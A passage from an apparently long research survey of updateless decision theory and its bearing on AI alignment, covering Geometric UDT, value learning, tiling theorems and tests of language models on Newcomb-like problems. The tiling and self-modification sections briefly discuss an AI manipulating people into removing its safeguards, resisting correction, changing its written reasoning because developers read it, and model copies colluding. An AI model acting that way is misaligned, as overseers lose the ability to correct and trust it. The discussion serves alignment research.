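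*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the cooperation that UDT promises. Its agents, like Wyeth's, predict their own actions, so they can treat a decision to cooperate as evidence that similar agents will cooperate too. A prior that favours simple worlds encourages this, because a world of similar agents takes less code to describe. If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with others' choices. Two identical agents can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A commenter on a forum post about the paper, also titled *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, described the theory as a rigorous EDT for agents that are part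 of their world, and noted that it is updateful and so not very close to UDT.

Such agents would still lose to the CDT agent in Dai's game. With the payoffs above, an agent that reasons from evidence cooperates whenever doing so raises the probability that its opponent cooperates by more than one quarter. When one of its two possible opponents is just like it and the other always defects, cooperating raises that probability by one half, so it cooperates and the CDT agent gets 5.

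## Puppies or rainbows: an updateless AI that must learn values

Many proposals for aligning an advanced AI have it learn human values from what it observes about people, because nobody knows how to write those values down in full. UDT seems to rule this out, because an updateless agent never revises the probabilities it uses to choose its policy. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski examines this apparent conflict using the example of an AI whose designers have narrowed human values down to two candidates, puppies and rainbows, and give each a probability of one half.

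Within three seconds of starting up, the AI will have observed people enough to know whether humans value rainbows or puppies. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies, which are harder to make, is worth 90 if humans value puppies. Filling it with the one humans don't value is worth nothing.

| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Expected value |
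|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make whichever humans don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make whichever humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The AI does best by finding out what people value and making that. Its prior stays at one half, but its policy can respond to what it sees, just as Dai's program predicted the balls from the urn without updating. Slepnev also reported, in the comments on Demski's *Complete Class* (2018), that value learning worked very nicely in UDT.

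### Values that extend to other worlds

The example assumes that each candidate value concerns only the world in which it is correct. If humans value puppies, it makes no difference what the AI would have made had they valued rainbows. Appel noticed that some values also concern other worlds, and named them "nosy neighbors".

Slepnev thought such values were irrational. He imagined someone who thanks Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, then adds that eating cows would have been wrong even if Zeus had revealed the opposite. Appel replied that someone considering a mathematical universe whose inhabitants approve of torture might reasonably hope for a cosmic ray to flip the sign of an agent's utility function there.

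It is less obvious how a utility function could express such a value. The function might take a world, described as a complete list of propositions marked true or false, and count the places where "there is a puppy here" is true. To represent uncertainty about values, it would first check the proposition that records what humans value, then count either puppies or rainbows. It would therefore count puppies only in puppy-world, the world where humans value them, and seems unable to take account of rainbow-world.

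But one world can contain facts about another. There may be a fact in puppy-world about what the AI would have done if humans had valued rainbows, or someone there may run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world. Demski argues that mathematics alone may be enough, since somewhere it contains a good description of both worlds. A utility function that counts the puppies in such descriptions assigns value to what happens in rainbow-world. Ordinary values can have the same effect if Omega simulates rainbow-world in puppy-world and creates or destroys real puppies depending on the result.

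Suppose both candidates are nosy and count the two worlds equally. If humans value rainbows, a policy of always making rainbows is worth 100 for rainbow-world and another 100 for puppy-world.

| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make whichever humans don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
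| Make whichever humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A UDT agent now makes rainbows whatever it observes, even if it is correctly certain that the people around it value puppies. Making puppies in puppy-world adds only ½ × 90 = 45 to the expected value under the prior. Making rainbows there adds ½ × 100k, where k is the weight that the rainbow hypothesis gives to rainbows in puppy-world. The AI makes rainbows in puppy-world if k is above 0.9. If puppies were harder to make and so worth only 20, a k just above 0.2 would be enough.

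The result also depends on the relative scale of two utility functions, which no observation can determine. The figures 100 and 90 are utilities under two different accounts of human values, and the scale of each function is arbitrary. If a designer multiplied the puppy figures by 1.2, the AI would fill both worlds with puppies.

Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, which counts against giving nosy hypotheses a prior probability of zero. A commenter suggested a similar fix, in which the AI wants only its own output, not all of reality, to match the values it has observed. Demski instead changes how the AI uses its prior, drawing on an earlier idea about priors that leave something out.

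### When the prior leaves something out

An agent can assign probabilities only to possibilities it has thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a new possibility. They worry that a commitment race could push an early AI into fixing its policy before it has thought of many possibilities.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. At first she considers only predictors who respond sensibly to her policy, so she plans to go straight whatever happens and expects the predictor to swerve. Then the predictor goes straight, and it occurs to her that some predictors may be crazy and go straight whatever her policy is.

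A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan even after it thinks of a new possibility. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now recognizes, and follows the best policy under that prior. Let c be the probability that Alice thinks she should have given to a crazy predictor. Going straight has an expected value of −10c and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves if c is above 10%. If she divides her prior equally between the two kinds of predictor, going straight is worth −5, so she swerves.

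This choice is still updateless because Alice does not condition on having seen the predictor go straight. If she sets c at 5%, she also goes straight, even though she is now heading for a crash and a sensible predictor who foresaw this would have swerved.

Open-mindedness can make Alice exploitable. A sensible predictor can go straight on purpose, knowing that this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so she gets −1 where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that doesn't revise its plan whenever doing so would expose it to such exploitation. They prefer the exploitable agent, because the other one sometimes has to follow a policy that is bad according to the prior it now accepts.

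Macé and colleagues do not settle how to choose the new prior. A popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the old probabilities. An agent that thought A twice as likely as B should still think so after becoming aware of C. Critics reply that becoming aware of C can itself be evidence about A and B. An open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, for example if it expected later revisions to give it beliefs or preferences that it now rejects. Macé and colleagues also leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values.

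In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski extends the worry to possibilities that the prior includes but weights badly. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of being in Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone with an updateful policy. On Earth, Omega offers the agent a counterfactual mugging. Under the prior, paying adds ½ × $4,950 to expected value, so the agent refuses if the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, even though it can see that it is on Earth.

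Lizard World works like No-mega, but Demski draws a broader conclusion. An agent that does not start out calibrated needs a broad prior to learn from, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds. A commenter objected that an ordinary Bayesian can also start with a high prior for a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski answered that evidence can lower a Bayesian's probability for such a god, while a UDT agent keeps using the original weight. Another commenter pointed out that worlds with opposite rewards might cancel out. Demski doubted they would cancel exactly, but admitted overstating how often the problem arises.

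### Geometric UDT

The same essay sketches Garrabrant and Appel's suggested remedy of choosing a policy as if the possibilities in the prior were negotiating with each other. Suppose an agent has $500 and Omega makes it five offers, each with the usual payoffs, that all depend on the same coin toss. If each branch's payoff from the bargain is the agent's wealth in that branch, and both branches get $0 without an agreement, the Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the agent's wealth in the two branches.

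| Payments on tails | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

A UDT agent that values every dollar equally pays all five times. The bargaining agent pays twice, because each further payment takes a larger share of what is left in the tails branch.

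Geometric UDT turns this sketch into a definition. The designer divides the prior P into hypotheses H₁, H₂, … that add up to P. The default, written π_b, is the policy that an updateful agent would follow. It could come from ordinary EDT, or from picking a hypothesis at random according to its updated probability. With u for utility, *Geometric UDT* selects

π* = argmax over π of Πᵢ [ E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b) ]

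where Π multiplies the terms for all the hypotheses. Each term is the gain over the default if that hypothesis is true. A policy that ignores the true hypothesis would do worse than the default by that hypothesis's standard, and bargaining excludes such policies.

This exclusion must be a separate rule because the product of two losses is positive, as a commenter noticed. In the original version of the example, where neither value is nosy, making whichever good humans don't value loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other. The product is 9,000, so without the exclusion the formula would select the worst policy on the list. In standard Nash bargaining, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes it, each party first discards every option that leaves it worse off than the default.

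Now take the nosy version. By default, the AI makes rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world, which is worth 100 if humans value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Suppose it instead turns a share x of rainbow-world over to puppies and a share y of puppy-world over to rainbows. The gains are

- if humans value rainbows: 100(y − x)
- if humans value puppies: 90(x − y)

Any gain for one hypothesis is a loss for the other, and the product is −9,000(x − y)², which is never above zero. No trade therefore improves on the default, and the AI can leave each world its own good instead of following the all-rainbow policy. The formula also gives zero whenever x and y are equal, even if both are one and each world gets the wrong good, so the rule needs a tie-break in favour of the default.

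Multiplying every puppy figure by 1.2 would not change this result, because scaling one party's utility by a constant does not change which option has the highest product in Nash bargaining. *Respecting Your Local Preferences* uses the same property in a different example.

### A case with gains from trade

Trade becomes possible if some resources suit one good better than the other. Suppose each world has a wet planet and a grassy planet. The wet planet can yield rainbows worth 90 or puppies worth 10, and the grassy planet can yield rainbows worth 50 or puppies worth 40. Both values are still nosy, with equal weight on both worlds.

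| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Expected value | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: each world makes its own good | 140 | 50 | 95 | 0 |
| Rainbows on every planet | 280 | 0 | 140 | excluded |
| Puppies on every planet | 0 | 100 | 50 | excluded |
| Rainbows on wet planets, puppies on grassy ones | 180 | 80 | 130 | 40 × 30 = 1,200 |

UDT chooses rainbows on every planet. Geometric UDT chooses the last policy, which also beats every other way of dividing the planets. Under that policy, people who value puppies get puppies worth 40 in their own world, instead of the default 50, plus another 40 in rainbow-world. They gain from this only if they care about rainbow-world. If the designer wrongly listed their values as nosy, they lose 10 and get nothing they want in return.

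Complete class theorems guarantee that any policy Pareto-efficient among the hypotheses maximizes expected utility under some prior, so Demski can describe Geometric UDT as ordinary UDT with a "fair" prior in place of the agent's "honest" one. In the planet example, the last policy is best under any prior that gives the rainbow hypothesis a probability between 10% and about 44%, which excludes the honest prior's 50%.

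The fair prior does not always explain the choice. In the nosy version without planets, it assigns the rainbow hypothesis a probability of 9/19 (about 47%), and under that prior all four policies are equally good. A reader of *Complete Class* made the general point in 2018 that one can rationalize the result of Nash bargaining as maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, but bargaining does not select the result that way.

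### Opposites and partitions

A single pair of opposed hypotheses can disable the rule. Suppose the list also includes a hypothesis that, in every world, humans hate rainbows exactly as much as they love them under the rainbow hypothesis. Any change in the number of rainbows is then a loss under one of the two. The AI could still produce the default number of rainbows on wet planets and use the grassy ones for extra puppies, which would be a loss under none of the hypotheses. But the gain under each of the opposed hypotheses would be zero, so the product would be zero and the rule would rank this improvement equal to the default.

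Demski also offers a version that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, but zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion can still block every trade. Demski expects the extreme case, in which every utility function on the list has an exact opposite, to be common with machine learning. The AI might then have to settle for satisfying a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that almost certainly includes human values, though nobody has yet specified how to choose one.

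The exponents do reduce another weakness, the outcome's dependence on how the designer divides up the prior. Suppose the puppy and rainbow hypotheses have 100 units of gain to share. Maximizing the product gives each 50. If the designer splits the puppy hypothesis into two identical halves, the puppy gain appears twice in the product, and puppies get two thirds of the total. With exponents, the two halves together count as much as the undivided hypothesis, and the shares stay equal.

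The agent's choices still depend partly on the partition, because it averages over possibilities within a hypothesis but not across hypotheses. *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* compares the possibilities within a hypothesis to a voting bloc. In counterfactual mugging, if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying Omega loses $100 under tails compared with the default of refusing, so a Geometric UDT agent refuses. If both belong to one hypothesis, paying gains $4,950 on average, so the agent pays. In the symmetric variant, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, paying gains $9,900 under each hypothesis, so the agent pays under either partition.

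The designer thus decides what the agent is updateless about by deciding where to draw the lines. This is more flexible than UDT, but it leaves the designer with a choice similar to the one in Demski's policy selection, where someone has to choose how early a logical inductor fixes its policy.

### Is making rainbows a mistake?

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* saw nothing in the example that needed fixing. If both candidate values really weigh the worlds equally, there is no point in finding out which world is real, and the AI should make whichever good takes fewer resources to make. On this view, the policy seems wrong only because the example omits something actual people want, which is for the AI to follow a good process for working out what they value. A properly built AI would do that instead of averaging over candidates.

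Demski replied that the 50% could describe either people's preferences or uncertainty about what they truly value. If people care equally about puppies and rainbows, the AI should make rainbows. If their true values are uncertain, the AI should serve those values, whatever they are, and filling puppy-world with rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe. The commenter answered that nosiness removes the difference, because whichever value is ours, we would be just as happy to impose it on a world that doesn't share it. Demski posted an earlier draft with the next reply, and in that draft seemed to recognize that this was a strong argument.

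Demski finally argues that we know Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they are. This is true compared with an updateful AI, since no hypothesis does worse than the default, but not compared with an AI that always makes rainbows. If humans value rainbows nosily, that AI achieves 200 and Geometric UDT achieves 100. So Geometric UDT gives up some expected value to insure against serving the wrong values entirely.

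One could defend the insurance with a worst-case rule like the one in infra-Bayesianism, a defence Demski mentions but doesn't adopt. Making what people value is worth at least 90 under either hypothesis, while always making the same good may be worth nothing. A more practical defence is that a 20% change in an arbitrary scale reverses the choice between puppies and rainbows, and no designer could be that sure of the numbers, though the commenter is right if the stated values are exact.

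### Acting on the human's prior

Demski had earlier proposed taking the prior from the human. *Policy Alignment* (2018) calls this idea "policy approval", a name that Demski then changed at Dai's suggestion. Let P_H and U_H be the human's probabilities and utilities. An AI that has information e should choose the action a that maximizes

Σₛ P_H(s | the AI does a when it has information e) · U_H(s)

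where s ranges over complete states of the world. This is UDT with the human's prior. The AI uses its own beliefs only to estimate P_H and U_H.

Policy approval avoids having to separate what people believe from what they want. An agent that ignores the possibility that love isn't real may think it very unlikely, or may not care what happens in that case, and its choices can be the same either way. Human error is a further difficulty. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show that behaviour alone does not uniquely determine both a person's goals and how rationally the person pursues them. Policy approval does not remove this problem, because the AI must still decide which human judgements are mistakes.

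An AI that learns U_H perfectly but relies on its own prior can act against the human's wishes. Suppose its prior includes the first million digits of π, and the human knows fewer than a hundred. If Omega proposes a mugging over a digit that only the AI knows, the AI refuses, even though the human would want it to pay. In another of Demski's examples, the AI expects a plan to go very well, the human expects it to go very badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. The value learner carries out the plan, unlike the policy-approval agent.

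The π case suggests that an updateless prior should contain the mathematics the human knows. This approach works for puppies and rainbows if the human knows which is valuable and only the AI is unsure, because a policy-approval AI estimates the human's beliefs from evidence and makes the valuable one. But if the human is also split evenly between two nosy values, the calculation by P_H again favours rainbows everywhere.

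Human beliefs are often bad, and an AI that acts on them may preserve their errors. One commenter imagined an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how it knows them, and argued that it should surely buy the ticket even if its owner would disapprove. Demski answered that an owner who trusts the AI's beliefs about lotteries would approve of its buying tickets in such cases, and an owner who doesn't has no reason to want it to. In the same way, the AI could rely on any algorithm whose judgement the human trusts more than their own, though this works only if people trust the right things.

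Dai worried that someone who is confused about what their prior should be may have nothing in it that an AI ought to learn and use uncritically. A more intelligent AI should work out probabilities for itself if they measure how real each possible world is, but it may have reason to adopt a person's probabilities if they measure how much that person cares about each world. Demski replied that people's priors already allow for philosophical arguments to change their minds, so the AI might put a lot of effort into looking for such arguments. But Demski did "not entirely" accept UDT, accepted the proposal only to the same extent, and doubted that any fixed prior deserves to be locked in forever. The same doubt applies to Kosoy's suggestion of learning the user's prior.

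By 2024 Demski had concluded in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that people are still working out which prior to endorse, and that an AI should not be updateless about the answer. Geometric UDT can take the candidate priors as its hypotheses. The AI then cannot disregard any prior on the list, but the list may lack the one people would endorse, because they may not have thought of it yet.

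## How much the alignment case should weigh

Despite having doubts about any fixed prior, Demski still thinks alignment researchers should study updateless agents. The usual argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. A capable AI will be able to change its own code, or will help to design its successors.
2. If it expects its later decisions to go against what it now wants, it has a reason to change how it makes them.
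3. Such a change could remove properties that its designers relied on for safety.
4. So its designers need to understand the decision procedure it would settle on.

Demski and colleagues apply the first premise even to systems whose makers try to rule out self-modification, partly because an AI could also manipulate people into removing its safeguards. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* suggested that researchers work on an easier case, in which the learning algorithm stays fixed, as it does in today's deep learning, while what it learns becomes very powerful. Demski answered that nobody knows how to rule out agents inside such a system that have their own preferences about self-improvement.

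The second premise is true of CDT, but it doesn't imply that a CDT agent would fully adopt UDT. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on 1 January. One Omega scanned it in December, another will scan it in February, and in March each offers it Newcomb's problem. The rewrite can affect only the February prediction, so the agent rewrites itself to take both boxes from the first Omega and one box from the second. If both predictors are 99% accurate, it expects $11,000 from the first and $990,000 from the second. An agent that had followed UDT all along would expect $990,000 from each.

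After the rewrite, the agent has no further reason to change its decision procedure, which is now updateless only about predictions it could still affect on 1 January. In Dai's three-player prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent has no reason to change its procedure at all. To predict which procedure an AI would end up using, its designers therefore need to know which one it starts with, and in a trained system that depends on the training.

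### Building, predicting and understanding

Designers could build an AI that follows UDT, use UDT to predict an AI built in some other way, or study UDT to become less confused about what an agent is. In 2018, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cited the third purpose in defending the institute's work, which did not aim to install a particular decision theory in a machine. Bensinger argued that developers who don't understand what good reasoning about counterfactuals is will only partly understand what they are doing when they design, inspect and repair a system that does such reasoning.

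The same year, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued against this. Shah claimed with some confidence that UDT and logical induction do little to explain AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, programs that had learned to play Go and the video game Dota 2, and that ordinary machine learning explains them better. Shah expected the same of the first powerful AI systems, but with less confidence.

One reply was that causal decision theory, game theory and probability theory greatly influenced how people built such programs, and that a successful theory of agents that are part of their world might one day be as useful. Shah accepted that this would refute the second claim, but would have been surprised if it happened and powerful AI came soon. Someone would have to find the theory, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before other methods produced powerful AI.

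Another reply compared the ideal reasoner to the Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine that sets a limit on the efficiency of real ones. More advanced agents should come closer to the ideal, because an agent that falls short loses out in ways others can exploit. Shah agreed that advanced AI would probably have consistent preferences, and that one could describe it as maximizing some utility function. But this doesn't mean that the function is simple, or that the AI works by calculating the expected utility of every action.

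Shah's forecast has held up well. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models, which companies built without a theory of updateless choice, and Demski wrote in late 2024 that results of this kind were still a long way from giving non-obvious practical advice. But Shah worried most about a world in which people can build powerful AI without such theory and it ends in catastrophe. In that world, being able to build the system without the theory is no evidence that people can make it safe without the theory. The objection to the theory there is the time it would take to become useful.

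### When an agent can trust its successors

Demski's research on tiling is the strongest current form of the alignment argument. It asks when one agent, the trustor, would prefer not to modify another, the trustee, if it had the chance. Demski and colleagues have four cases in mind:

| Trustor | Trustee | What a theorem would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | That a system keeps its safety properties as it changes |
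| Any agent | Itself later | That its decision theory does not recommend its own replacement |
| Human | AI | That people would have no cause to wish they had built the system differently |
| AI | Human | That the system is content to let people correct it or shut it down |

Earlier work required an agent to prove that its successor's actions would be acceptable, but Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way. Demski has since lost interest in the logical approach, and would rather show that a whole system has a property than have the system prove something about every action.

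The theorem for UDT1.1, which picks its whole policy at once, is easy to prove but says little about trust, because one calculation has already made every choice. A realistic trustor can't work out in advance what a more capable trustee will do. It has to rely on general knowledge of how the trustee decides. Demski and colleagues therefore return to UDT1, which chooses its response to each observation separately. Suppose such an agent could rewrite its response to some other observation. Their main argument that it gains nothing by doing so goes roughly like this:

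1. Rewriting the response is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite it, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an act now and a response to the other observation.
3. The agent expects its own way of choosing the other response to do at least as well as that best combination.
4. The agent knows that it will choose in this way, so its best act without any rewriting is worth at least as much as rewriting.

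The theorem covers only rewrites that change a single response and don't set off further rewrites. The third step is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. This nearly defeats the purpose, because even though the agent doesn't have to foresee its choice, it must value that choice as accurately as if it did.

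*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this assumption. If the agent undervalues its own future choice by at most ε, rewriting can look at most ε better than not rewriting, because the later steps don't enlarge the error. An agent that undervalues its choice by $5 would pay no more than $5 to replace it. The error shrinks only if the agent learns, and for that the paper must either assume more about how the agent's choices in different situations are related or require the agent to explore. Requiring exploration is awkward in a safety argument because some things are dangerous to try even once.

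The first step assumes, like the theorem for UDT1.1, that only outward behaviour affects utility. Some assumption like this is necessary, because an environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves. But AI developers can read a model's written reasoning and retrain the model because of what they find. Such a model may have a reason to change how it thinks even if its actions stay the same, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

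The larger limitation is that these theorems apply to any utility function. An agent with harmful goals would have no more reason to rewrite itself than one with good goals. An agent that sees no reason to change its own policy also won't necessarily let people change it. If it expects its policy to be the best available by its own utility function, it will usually expect outside interference to make things worse.

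Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* concedes that researchers could settle how tiling works under logical uncertainty without learning much about when people can trust AI, because those results mainly concern systems whose values someone has fully specified. Demski hopes to close this gap by combining open-minded updatelessness with uncertainty about values, so that an AI could defer to people who don't fully know what they want. Demski has not yet published a theorem on this, and when writing *Seeking Collaborators* knew of nobody else still working on tiling.

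The profile by MATS describes a more modest standard, which is that researchers should at least keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion, because a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it. The tiling papers meet that standard, and their assumptions show that they imply little so far about a real system.

### Reasons not to build an updateless AI

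Dai no longer fully endorses UDT and strongly opposes building it into AI. Dai still considers it better than any other specific approach, but it has many open problems and someone may find a replacement. A person who follows UDT because it seems right can stop when it no longer does, but an AI with UDT built in would keep it until it decided otherwise, which it would never do if the theory is reflectively consistent.

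This makes the main attraction of UDT a danger until the theory is finished, because reflective consistency preserves whatever the designers put in, including a mistaken prior or a bad account of how choices are correlated. Dai has since turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell whether it is going well. An AI good at such reasoning could help people correct a decision theory rather than just inherit one.

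One reply is that a UDT agent need not be as rigid as this makes it sound. Demski and colleagues modify counterfactual mugging so that Omega's coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses first. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega considers what the agent would have done on tails *after seeing those same tosses*. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent should then estimate the bias from the tosses and pay if it puts the probability of tails below 100/101, just as if it had updated on them. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of how the practice tosses landed.

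A UDT agent ignores evidence only when it expects to gain by doing so. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, so that a poor early guess about mathematics does little harm once the agent knows better. They don't yet know how to achieve this. With ordinary evidence, a designer can list the possible observations. But an agent that is still thinking changes its beliefs without observing anything, and a complete description of those beliefs is too large for a logical inductor to assign it a probability at that stage. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the size problem, but other problems remain.

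Wyeth objects to UDT on practical grounds. Wyeth considers a theory of intelligence useful if the arbitrary details of its definitions don't matter much, an agent can learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified, and the usual methods of training neural networks can optimize a smooth version of it. UDT relies on logical induction, for which Wyeth sees no such version. Wyeth also worries that an agent designed for every mathematically possible universe would adapt slowly to ours.

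Wyeth thinks FDT is probably correct where it applies, but rarely does better than CDT unless agents are simple programs that someone can copy perfectly. This is the weakest of Wyeth's points, because companies already run many exact copies of language models, which are far from simple, and whether those copies could collude is already a practical safety question. Still, different instructions and random sampling can lead copies to make different choices, so identical code doesn't establish how closely their decisions are linked.

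Wyeth would not be surprised if an AI discovered and adopted a theory like UDT as it surpassed human intelligence, and is unsure whether this would endanger the AI's alignment. Researchers would then need to understand updateless agents even if nobody deliberately built one. Dai's and Wyeth's objections are strong reasons not to build UDT into a system now, but much weaker reasons not to study it.

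### A wrong turn, or a sound intuition?

Dai recalled in 2023 that UDT had at first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, including anthropic reasoning, Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and cooperation with a copy. Nobody knew then how long its open problems would remain unsolved. Kosoy summarized Dai's new position as saying that researchers had made no progress on these problems and had reached a dead end, so UDT might have been entirely the wrong approach. Dai found this summary a little too strong but basically right.

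Kosoy answered that learning theory had since made a lot of progress on agents, which supported UDT. In Kosoy's view, none of the old formalizations is correct, but the intuition behind UDT and its recommendations in many specific cases are largely justified. Kosoy thought the remaining problems were to understand the monotonicity principle and complete the theory of haggling agents.

They agree that no existing version of UDT is right and that the problems are still open. They disagree about how much a partial success in learning theory should count. Dai has often seen an approach come close to solving a philosophical problem, only for new problems to appear, and so was reluctant to change position for such an early-stage theory. Dai admitted that this kind of scepticism had once backfired badly, when Bitcoin's inventor contacted Dai, who paid little attention.

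Indexical values illustrate the difference. Dai treats UDT's inability to represent them as an unsolved problem. Kosoy compares them to hyperbolic discounting, and thinks copies that want different things have failed to be rational and should settle their differences by a kind of internal negotiation. On this view, people might really be selfish, but a theory of rationality wouldn't have to preserve their selfishness. That is a reasonable standard for designing an AI, but an AI that has to serve selfish people must still represent what they want.

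Later results favour Kosoy on problems with a single agent and a predictor. Infra-Bayesian agents follow most of UDT's recommendations there, and infra-Bayesianism now has regret bounds. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from a theory designed for some other purpose, because implementing UDT was one of infra-Bayesianism's aims from the start.

Dai's caution looks justified for problems with several agents, since the account of haggling is still unproved. The monotonicity problem and the choice of a prior also remain open.

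### Learning theory under the same test

Kosoy holds that models of the world must be learnable. For alignment, this suggests starting with a proof that an AI can learn its user's beliefs and values, and will then do nearly as well as the best policy by the user's standards. Such a regret bound would address the human–AI relationship directly, whereas the tiling theorems mostly leave the AI's values for other work to specify.

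But a bound on average regret does not rule out disaster. Suppose a vault pays $1 a day once it is open. There are 1,000 possible codes, and a single wrong code locks the vault for good. Whatever learning algorithm the agent uses, there is some code that it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering first. If that code is the right one, the agent loses at least 99.9 cents a day on average, forever, compared with a policy that starts with the right code. Learning theorists call such irreversible mistakes traps, and many regret bounds assume either that there are none or that the agent starts afresh after each episode.

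The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, lists learning theory among its priorities. The institute's *Learning Theory* describes a result that is still missing, an algorithm whose average regret vanishes even when the environment contains traps and lies outside the agent's hypothesis class, with password-guessing games as the standard test. Given the example above, such a result would have to compare the agent with something weaker than a policy that already knows the password.

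Another goal of the agenda is to obtain guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware used for leading AI systems, rather than idealized agents that no computer could run. One suggestion is to find a simplicity-based prior for which planning time grows only polynomially with the length of a hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues have built an infra-Bayesian learner, but it handles only toy problems. The agenda also lists open questions about agents that are part of their environment, and about whether infra-Bayesian learners reach an equilibrium when they repeatedly meet new opponents.

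Most of the agenda covers how neural networks train, why they generalize as they do and how they come to exploit flawed rewards, which has little to do with Kosoy's theory. Even on these topics, UK AISI notes a significant gap between the theoretical models and how companies train their systems. It cites Kosoy's work in several of its problems, but also asks for principles of agency that stay valid after self-improvement, which is the concern behind tiling. Listing a question shows that a funder considers it worth pursuing, not that one school has the answer. Demski, for comparison, was running the tiling project without funding in late 2024.

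By this test, neither theory can yet certify a real AI system. Learning theory still has the better claim to priority, because it addresses how an agent forms its beliefs, which UDT takes as given, and because its experiments can fail. That claim is weakest for choices an agent makes only once, such as a commitment it can't undo, because the agent can't learn from its mistakes and has to rely on something like a well-chosen prior.

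### How language models answer

Whether UDT helps to predict AI systems can now be tested in part by asking them about decision problems. In early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* put Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty and the Smoking Lesion to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven took one box and answered 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, which corresponds to a probability of 2/3 for tails in the version described earlier. Six chose to smoke in the Smoking Lesion, and the seventh declined to give a personal answer. One-boxing and smoking together match FDT better than CDT or the usual reading of EDT.

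The author calls this an exploration and admits that the wording may have influenced the answers. A follow-up question replaced the $1,000,000 with $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, and the author suggests that models that switch were not reasoning from principle. But EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend taking both boxes in this version unless the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01. Grok 4 did a similar calculation and still took one box, so its answer departed from all three theories.

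DTBench is a more systematic test. Epoch AI describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test whether a model understands Newcomb-like problems and have correct answers, all checked by a second expert. Random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to one-box. Anthropic includes the 407 questions in an index of conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can practically verify. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on Newcomb-like questions with correct answers were also more likely to one-box.

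The attitude scores need careful interpretation. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) reproduces a question in which an AI assistant notices that a program will learn to act more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent. The model must decide whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but a model could give it without agreeing with CDT.

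Stated attitudes may also have little to do with behaviour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that models can be induced to cooperate by a signal that the other player is similar to them. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, where two random players would agree about 34% of the time. This measure is a practical but loose substitute for the logical dependence that UDT needs. Two models may agree about Newcomb's problem because they learned from the same texts, and still choose independently in a game.

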